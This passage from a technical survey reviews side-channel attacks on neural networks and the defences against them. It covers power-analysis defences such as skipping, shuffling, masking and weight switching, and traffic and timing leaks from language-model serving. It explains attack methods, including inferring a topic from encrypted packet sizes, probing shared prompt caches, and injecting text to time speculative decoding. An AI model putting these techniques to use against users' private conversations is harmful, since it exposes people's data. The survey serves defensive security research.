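| Network | Original accuracy | Loss, purely random skipping | Loss, important pixels kept | Extra running time, important pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 93.15% | 3.48% | 1.72% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.06% | 5.71% | 2.74% | 0.58% |
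| GoogleNet | 92.84% | 3.78% | 2.87% | 2.23% |

Skipping calculations does not save time here, because checking whether to skip one takes longer than doing it. The first layer goes from 6 processor cycles per calculation to about 17.5, according to Ding and colleagues' formula. The total time increases only slightly because the first layer is a small part of the network.

### Estimating the extra traces

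The security estimate uses a rule from earlier research on power analysis. If an operation happens at the moment the attacker examines in only a share $\hat p$ of runs, the attack needs $1/\hat p^2$ times as many traces. The average signal scales with $\hat p$ and its variance with $\hat p^2$, and the number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the signal's variance relative to the noise. For example, if the operation happens at that moment in half of the runs, the attack needs four times as many traces.

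Suppose the device skips each pixel with probability one half and the attacker wants the fifth weight. The attacker has to bet on one particular history, for example that the device used all four earlier pixels. That history and the use of the fifth pixel together involve five random choices, so the chance is 1/32 and the attack needs $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times as many traces. For the weight in position $j$, and a device that uses each pixel with probability $p$, the factor is

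$$R = \frac{1}{\left(p \cdot \max(p,\,1-p)^{\,j-1}\right)^2}$$

(One passage in the paper prints the exponent with the wrong sign, but the later derivation has it right.)

A skip rate of one half gives the best protection for most weights. If the device used 90% of pixels, the attacker could guess that it had skipped nothing, and the factor would not reach 1,000 until the 33rd weight. The factor would reach 1,000 at the 12th weight if the device used only 10% of pixels, because the attacker could guess that it had skipped every earlier pixel. Measurements on a microcontroller agreed well with the formula.

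The formula assumes that the attacker uses only one history at a time. Ding and colleagues also calculated a limit for a stronger attacker, who somehow combines all the histories that put the weight at the same moment. If the device used two of the first four pixels, the fifth weight comes third, and there are six ways to choose those two pixels. The chance rises from 1/32 to 6/32. At a skip rate of one half, the two calculations give these factors:

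| Position of the weight | Extra traces, one history | Extra traces, histories combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3rd | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5th | 1,024 times | 28 times |
| 10th | about 1 million times | 66 times |
| 160th | more than $10^{96}$ times | about 1,000 times |

Against the stronger attacker, the protection grows only roughly in proportion to the weight's position. Ding and colleagues consider such an attack very hard to carry out. They add that 160 weights are less than a fifth of the 864 in MobileNetV2's first layer, and that an attacker would need about 70% of the layer's weights to reproduce its behavior. But the layer has 32 filters of 27 weights each, and the running sum restarts for each filter. If the attacker could tell where each sum began, no weight would be later than 27th in its sequence, and the factor would be at most about 170.

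Ding and colleagues count a defense as successful if it increases the number of traces an attack needs by a factor of 1,000, because an attack that took 1,000 traces would then take a million, which they describe as a common threshold for an impractical attack. That standard looks low, since the BarraCUDA attack on a small GPU recorded about 15 million traces in ten days, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

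### How the skipping showed in the traces

Ding and colleagues did not release their code, so Casalino and colleagues rebuilt the defence from the published description, for the same type of processor, and made their version public. The attack therefore broke a reconstruction rather than the original code, but the reconstruction follows the sequence of checks in the original paper.

Before each calculation, the processor checks whether the pixel is important. If it is not, a random bit determines whether the processor skips it. The processor runs a different sequence of instructions for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it uses, and a pixel that it skips, and each sequence leaves a pattern of its own length and shape in the trace. An attacker who can distinguish these patterns knows which pixels went into each running sum and can again predict the sum. The important pixels also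 appear in the same order in every run, so the attacker can line up the parts of the traces where the processor handles them.

The original paper contained a hint of this. Ding and colleagues counted different numbers of cycles for the two outcomes of a check when they calculated the running time, but their security estimate assumed that the attacker could not see which outcome had occurred.

Casalino and colleagues tested a network whose first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They tried to recover seven weights per neuron, five of them important, using 50,000 traces and a skip rate of one half. An ordinary attack recovered 34 of the 35 weights without the defence but only 3 of the 25 important ones with it, so skipping did hinder an attacker who ignored the patterns. An attacker who used them recovered 24 of the 25, or 96%. The attack on the unprotected network had also failed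 to recover the missing weight.

The attack also recovered all ten unimportant weights, which Casalino and colleagues had not expected. The chip seems to leak information about one weight while it processes the next, and each of the ten came just before an important weight. If an unimportant weight were further from the next important one, the number of traces needed to recover it would double with every unimportant weight in between.

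The test made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights of the same neuron. With real photographs, the device would start with a long run of unimportant pixels in the corner, whose weights are harder to recover. But the attacker chooses the inputs and could probably set those pixels to zero, as in Kraken, so that their weights add nothing to the sum.

### Why better code would not be enough

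A programmer could remove the difference between important and unimportant pixels by using the same instructions for every unskipped pixel. Casalino and colleagues describe such a version and argue, without testing it, that it would also fail. Skipping a calculation is still different from doing it, so the attacker can see which pixels the device skipped on each run. Any pixel that the device never skips is probably important. With a skip rate of one half, an unimportant pixel has about a one in a million chance of never being skipped in 20 runs. The attacker can therefore work out the map of important pixels and continue as before.

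They therefore blame the design rather than one version of the code. The device always uses the important pixels, which keeps the network accurate but also lets the attack succeed, because the attacker can always line those pixels up.

One possible fix is to make a skipped calculation look exactly like a real one and take as long. This would remove the pattern, but each weight would again appear at a fixed moment in the trace, leaving only the uncertainty about the running sum. Another is to skip calculations purely at random, without treating any pixels as important. This would lose more accuracy, and an attacker who could see which pixels the device had skipped would still know what each sum contained.

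### Shuffling the calculations

A device can also do all the calculations in a random order, which is called shuffling. This doesn't reduce accuracy because the sum is the same in any order. Ding and colleagues cite an 18% increase in latency for an earlier shuffling design and a 127% increase in processor cycles for masking, another established defence. Both figures come from designs that protect more than the first layer, which accounts for part of MACPruning's advantage.

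*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of one shuffling defence estimated an attacker would need about 47 million traces, even for a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons. The defence hid the calculations well but, like MACPruning, did not hide its random choices. Other researchers then found that the device revealed the order while choosing it. The usual method, the Fisher-Yates algorithm, draws a random number for each place in the order, divides it by the number of items left, and uses the remainder to pick an item. If the number is 48 and ten items are left, the remainder is 8. The power drawn during the division depends on the numbers involved, so an attacker could find the remainder, reconstruct the order and put the pieces of each trace back in sequence.

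Puškáč and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it no longer divides the true number. Suppose the device stores two secret numbers, 3 and 7, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. To find the remainder of 48 divided by 10, it multiplies 48 by 3 to get 144, adds a random multiple of 10, say 50, and divides the resulting 194 by 10, which leaves 4. It then multiplies 4 by 7 to get 28 and reduces that to 8 by subtraction instead of division. An attacker who watches the division sees only 194 and 4.

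Compared with ordinary shuffling, this takes 4% more time for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% more for one of 1,000. It also needs memory for two lists of secret numbers, each as long as the largest layer. Correlation power analysis failed against it on a small network. The security argument covers the known attack on the division, but other steps may still reveal the order. The method subtracts only when a total has become too large, which can leave a visible pattern unless the programmer disguises it.

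### Masking every value

Masking splits each value into random parts, called shares, and does the calculation on each share separately. Suppose a neuron has weights of +1 and −1 and receives pixels of 90 and 40, so the correct sum is 50. The device draws the random numbers 37 and 112, and splits the pixels into 37 + 53 and 112 − 72. The first shares give 37 − 112 = −75, and the second give 53 − (−72) = 125. These add up to 50, but an attacker who measures only one of the two calculations sees numbers that change at random on every run.

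This approach is better justified than skipping or shuffling because cryptographers have proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who observes fewer than all the shares learns nothing about the value. Using more shares forces the attacker to combine more measurements, but it also requires more computation. To multiply two masked values, the device must multiply every share of one by every share of the other, so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of shares, from four with two shares to nine with three.

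*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) was the first work to apply masking to a neural network in hardware. Classifying a handwritten digit on an FPGA took 3,192 cycles without masking and 7,248 with it, which is the source of the 127% figure. The masked design also used about 2.7 times as many of the chip's basic logic units.

The attack succeeded with 200 traces without random masks. When masks were used, an attack on single measurements failed even with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack, which exploits both shares at once, succeeded with about 3,700. That is only 18 times as many as without masking, far below the factors estimated for MACPruning, but this figure comes from a real attack designed to defeat masking. Dubey and colleagues also measured on a board with unusually little noise. Masking helps more on a noisy device, because an attacker who combines two measurements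 also combines their noise.

They also found a leak that does not occur in ciphers. Arithmetic in many ciphers wraps around, with 0 following 255, so a share reveals nothing about the value. Neural networks use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. For an 8-bit pixel brighter than 128, the second share is positive about 75% of the time, and for a darker one only about 25%. The designers protected the sign with circuits meant to draw the same power for either result, but a statistical test could still distinguish the two signs after 40,000 traces.

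The same team masked every operation in *BoMaNet* (2020), which took 5.9 times the circuit area. The abstract reports a 3.5% increase in latency, while Puškáč and colleagues give the increase as 3.5 times. A later version used wrap-around arithmetic to reduce the overhead of masking. A proof about shares doesn't cover physical effects outside its assumptions, and according to Puškáč and colleagues, other researchers broke the later version using power leakage caused by heat.

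### Switching between versions of the weights

Most of these defences need control over the order of calculations or the design of the chip. Google's Edge TPU, a ready-made chip for running neural networks, offers neither. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025, revised 2026), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues instead trained several versions of each layer's weights and had the device choose one version per layer at random on each run. Three layers with two versions each give eight possible networks.

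Training sends each batch of images through a random combination of versions and updates only those versions, so every combination has to work. A penalty pushes the versions of a layer apart, whereas the penalty in TraintoDefend pulls neurons together. The chip cannot follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version 2", so it multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, it runs all the versions in random order and keeps one output.

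Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a standard test that compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. Switching versions leaves the average difference between the two groups unchanged but makes the traces within each group vary more. From this, they derived a limit on the score:

$$t \le \frac{K}{\sqrt{A\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,d^2 + B}}$$

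Here $V$ is the number of versions and $d$ is the distance between the two most similar ones. $K$, $A$ and $B$ depend on the device, and two measurements are enough to predict the score for other settings. The factor $(V-1)/V$ rises only from 0.5 with two versions to 0.875 with eight, so making the versions more different helps more than adding versions. The limit is based on a simplified model of the signal, and the measured scores differed from the predictions by about 12 on average.

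These are the highest scores for a small digit classifier:

| Layer | Unprotected, 100,000 traces | Two versions, 100,000 traces | Eight very different versions, 20,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 155 | 152 | 42 |
| Second | 312 | 101 | slightly above 4.5 |

The last column looks better than it should because it is based on fewer traces, and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, its scores would be about 2.2 times as high, or roughly 94 for the first layer and 10 for the second. Kurian and colleagues attribute the first layer's high scores to the inputs, which the defence does not hide. An attacker who chooses the inputs learns nothing new from that part of the signal, so these scores may overstate the danger to the weights.

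The defence changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but it made the models 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. The digit classifier with eight versions also took 30 times as long to train and needed 4.3 times as much storage. For a larger image network, the team protected only the first two layers, which earlier researchers had attacked. This added 4% to the model's size but made it 3.2 times slower.

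Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover any weights, so the number of traces a real attack would need is unknown. An attacker needs only one version of each layer to make a working copy. With eight versions, each runs an eighth of the time, so the inverse-square rule used for MACPruning suggests that recovering one would take roughly 64 times as many traces. An attacker who could tell from a trace which version was running would need far fewer.

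## Timing leaks from faster language-model serving

Someone watching a network connection can see when the pieces of a language model's encrypted answer arrive and how large they are, though they cannot measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. In *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), two Microsoft researchers used this information to recognise conversations about a chosen topic. Many techniques that speed up language models reveal more, because they save work on some texts but not others.

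### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, because it adds a constant number of bytes. If one packet contains the word "a" and another contains "laundering" with the same formatting, the second is nine bytes larger. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the packets' sizes and the time between them.

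McDonald and Bar Or generated 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions from the traffic, and held back 20 versions for testing.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its average precision over all levels of recall, on which guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and above 98% for 12. (The paper's text gives 17 as above 98%, but its table does not support this.) Scores were lowest, between 71% and 78%, for Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's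 Phi-3.5. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone.

Few real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting with one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those models, the observer could find half.

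These projections depend on very few events. The published figures fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, and a precision of 100% means that the classifier flagged none of them. If it had flagged one, the projected number of false alarms in 10,000 conversations would have been about 4.3. An observer who catches 10% of the target conversations finds an average of 0.1 for every 10,000 others, so the precision would be

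$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+4.3} \approx 2.3\%$$

This is the figure that McDonald and Bar Or give for several models at that level of recall, so a single false alarm may lower precision from 100% to 2.3%. Even a classifier with no false alarms in 2,340 questions could have a true false-alarm rate of about 13 in 10,000. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, cautions that the precision figures are projections and depend on the volume and diversity of the test data. But the attack improved as the classifiers received more training data, and a real observer could combine several conversations from the same person.

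McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI, and later Microsoft, added a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed piece of an answer, containing random text of varying length. Mistral added a similar field called "p". In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft, which was judging its own fix, no longer considers the attack on its service a practical risk. That is plausible despite the high score, because even a few false alarms make the attack nearly useless for detecting a rare topic.

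Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran their own models and trained a classifier to sort conversations into six types, such as coding, mathematics and summarising. Using only the traffic from the model to the user, it was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They also tested groups of AI agents working together on a task. A classifier used one agent's traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task the group was doing, and was right 66.5% to 78% of the time. In both tests the attacker knew the possible answers in advance, which makes the problem easier than real surveillance.

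### Work that depends on the text

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024), two Google DeepMind researchers divided methods of speeding up language models by whether the work depends on the text. Quantisation speeds up every token in the same way. Other methods do less work where the text is easy or familiar, so an observer who can measure the work learns something about the text. Four common designs do this:

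| Design | What varies with the text | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | The number of tokens produced per step | Anyone watching the connection |
| Shared prompt cache | The time until the first token | Other customers of the same service |
| Mixture of experts | Which parts of the model run, and how busy each is | Mainly someone running a program on the same hardware |
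| Early stopping | The number of layers used | Anyone who can time the answer |

**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Checking five tokens takes the large model much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token, and the process repeats. The small model can easily predict a count from 1 to 50, so the large model accepts most of the drafted tokens and the answer arrives quickly. For a list of random numbers, the large model rejects more of them.

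Carlini and Nasr tested five methods of this general kind on open models. After ten messages, they could tell conversations about medical advice from conversations about coding with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy. On the ChatGPT website, where they used both timing and packet sizes, they made the same distinction from a single message with about 80% accuracy. They also identified which of ten languages the user had asked for, with about 49% accuracy. These attacks may need regular retraining. One classifier for GPT-3.5 worked well for a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

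An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt, but cannot read the answer, can learn more. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a confusingly worded question about whether its first digit is 7. The small model always drafts "no". If the digit is 7, the large model usually rejects that draft, which delays the second token. In tests on an open model, such a question produced the expected timing difference 97% of the time. The attacker could then repeat this for the other digits.

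When the large model accepts several drafted tokens, the server often sends them in one packet. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, found that packet sizes reveal much more than timing does. They put a model on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions the user had asked. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from timing, compared with 2% for guessing. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%, but packet sizes worked as well as before.

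Those figures are for a low temperature, at which the model gives similar answers each time. At a temperature of 1, the attacker's accuracy using packet sizes fell to 24%. The attacker had also recorded answers to exactly the same 50 questions beforehand. In separate tests on three other speculative methods, users asked reworded versions of the questions, and the best accuracy for each method was between 19% and 40%.

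**Prompt caches** store the intermediate results that a model computes while reading a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse them and start answering sooner. When customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and measure how long the first token takes to arrive. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

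Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of them. The researchers compared 250 response times for the second prompt with 250 for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache. DeepSeek also cached prompts, but with no detectable effect on timing, so it is not among the eight.

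The seven providers included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

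They could not use the leak to read an unknown prompt. The attacker would have to guess it token by token, and one wrong token would make every later guess fail. Each guess also enters the cache, so a fast response to a repeated guess may only show that the attacker sent it before. The attack worked poorly on short prompts too. It is more likely to succeed when the attacker already knows most of the text, as with a standard form with a few blanks for personal details.

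**Mixture-of-experts models** send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, so they can have many parameters without using all of them for every token. According to *MoEcho* (2025), an attacker can learn about the prompt from the number of tokens sent to each expert while the model reads it, and about the answer from the sequence of experts used while the model writes it. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) advises developers to treat records of which experts a model selects as sensitive, but does not explain how to obtain them from a side channel.

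*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that did obtain them, by timing a matrix multiplication unit in Intel processors. The attack identified the chosen expert every time, but the model was small and its two experts had very different sizes, with 24 layers in one and 16 or fewer in the other. Large commercial models usually have experts of equal size, which would make the choice harder to detect from timing.

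Mixture-of-experts models can leak information even if an attacker measures no timing. Under one efficient scheme, each expert selects which tokens to process from a batch that may contain several users' prompts, so one user's tokens can affect how the model handles another's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows how an attacker whose prompts are in the same batch could use this to recover another user's prompt, though it describes the attack as currently infeasible against real systems. It suggests defences such as adding randomness to the routing or the batch order.

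Early-stopping networks, also called multi-exit networks, can answer easy inputs after running only some of their layers. The response time shows roughly where the network stopped. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022), the attacker uses the stopping point to help decide whether a record was in the training data. This probably works because a network tends to be more confident about records it was trained on, and so stops earlier.

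An attacker who supplies the model can make this leak worse. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) considers a cloud provider that cannot see users' inputs or the model's answers, but can measure how long the model takes to respond. The provider manipulates the model so that it stops at a chosen layer when an input has a particular sensitive property, then identifies those inputs by their response time.

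### What timing reveals about the model

The prompt-caching audit also revealed part of a model's architecture. In a decoder-only model, the results for each token depend only on earlier tokens, so the model can reuse them when a prompt begins the same way but ends differently. In an encoder, every token affects every other, so a different ending makes the stored results useless. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused results between prompts with different endings and concluded that it is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

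Timing can also show when a provider adopts faster methods. Carlini and Nasr compared three releases of GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A January 2024 preview was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones. Their attack became more accurate with each release.

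An observer can also often tell which model is answering. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the model from encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy among ten candidates and 92% among twenty. They could distinguish two models with the same architecture but different training, so the traffic identifies the whole system and not just its design. The attacker must first record traffic from every candidate, so the method cannot reveal the design of an unknown model. By contrast, attackers have used output scores to calculate the exact width of models whose design was secret.

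An attacker with access to the hardware can learn more about a model's design. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, an attack called Leaky DNN recovered the sizes of a network's layers from delays that occur when a shared GPU switches between users' programs.

A provider may also leak data used to speed up the model. REST, a form of speculative decoding, drafts tokens by looking up phrases in a store of text instead of using a small model. When several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the phrase was in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. If a provider had filled the store with its customers' conversations, the attack would expose the customers as well.

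### What it costs to hide the differences

The simplest way to stop packet sizes from leaking information is to pad every packet to the same length. When Wei and colleagues padded the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes, their attack did no better than guessing. This made the text 230 times as long, which implies an average of about 4.5 bytes per packet before padding. Total traffic would grow much less, because packets also contain formatting. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude's service wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so padding would increase a packet from about 155 bytes to 1,174, or 7.6 times.

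Random padding adds less overhead but is less reliable. Adding up to 48 random bytes made the text at most 8.7 times as long and reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing for two kinds of speculative decoding. For REST, the attacker still identified the question 27% to 34% of the time.

A server can also send tokens in groups, which adds no data but makes the text appear in jumps. McDonald and Bar Or found that groups of five removed most of the risk for most models they tested. GPT-4o mini was an unexplained exception, with its score falling only from 98.2% to 94.8%. When Wei and colleagues combined the tokens from 20 steps of speculative decoding, accuracy fell to about 10% for two methods but only to 52% for REST. Sending fake packets at random times avoids the delay, but it doubled or tripled the traffic and lowered the score for GPT-4o mini only from 98.1% to 93.3%.

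Timing can reveal a task even when sizes are protected. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every size-related measurement from their classifier for groups of agents, it still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

To hide both, a server can send packets of equal size at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty packet, and if several are ready, all but one must wait. Suppose that five tokens are ready after 10, 30, 40, 130 and 150 milliseconds:

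| Token | Ready | Sent, with a packet every 20 ms | Sent, with a packet every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 30 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 40 ms | 60 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 130 ms | 140 ms | 160 ms |
| 5 | 150 ms | 160 ms | 200 ms |

At the faster rate, the server sends eight packets, three of them empty, so traffic rises by 60%. Each token waits 12 ms on average. At the slower rate, no packet is empty, but the average wait is 48 ms. Carlini and Nasr measured this trade-off with real response times. Sending a token every 10 ms added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 ms increased traffic by less than 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 ms.

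They conclude that a constant rate would stop their attacks completely. However, they deliberately excluded the answer's length from those attacks, and a constant rate still reveals it because the stream ends when the answer does. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the total number of tokens helped reveal the language of a translation. To hide the length too, the server would have to keep sending empty packets after the answer ends.

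The most direct remedy for cache leaks is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. But a separate cache for each account may not protect people who share an account without knowing it. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) examines this risk at OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many model providers. If OpenRouter sends all these requests under its own account, a provider might treat those customers as one user.

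Separate caches do not hide a model's architecture, because an attacker can test for it with a single account. To hide it, the provider would have to stop caching or delay every cached response to match the timing of an uncached one. The delay still lets the provider save computation, but users no longer get faster answers. *Mirage* (2026) limits this slowdown by delaying cached responses only during a lockdown phase. Even during lockdown, a request should take no longer than a slow uncached one.

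The same choice arises for networks that stop early. Delaying every answer to match the slowest possible one hides the stopping point completely but removes the speed gain. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* therefore proposes TimeGuard, which adds a random delay instead. An attacker who can send the same input many times could probably average out that delay.

### Less work, or the same work every time

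A model that does less work can leak more through its timing if the amount of work depends on the input. Suppose one model takes 20 ms for every token, and another takes 5 ms for easy tokens and 30 ms for hard ones. If 80% of tokens are easy, the second model averages only 10 ms per token, but its timing shows which passages were hard. Speculative decoding, early stopping and skipping multiplications by zero all create this kind of leak, and the last can reveal a classifier's answer. Quantising a model or distilling it into a smaller one does not, because the resulting model still does the same work for every token.

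A fixed amount of work per token protects only against attacks that measure that work. Most of the models in *Whisper Leak* sent one token at a time, and the lengths of those tokens revealed the topic even when timing revealed little. The server therefore also has to make its packets uniform. A fixed schedule can also help an attacker who measures power, because correlation power analysis needs each weight to be used at the same moment in every run.
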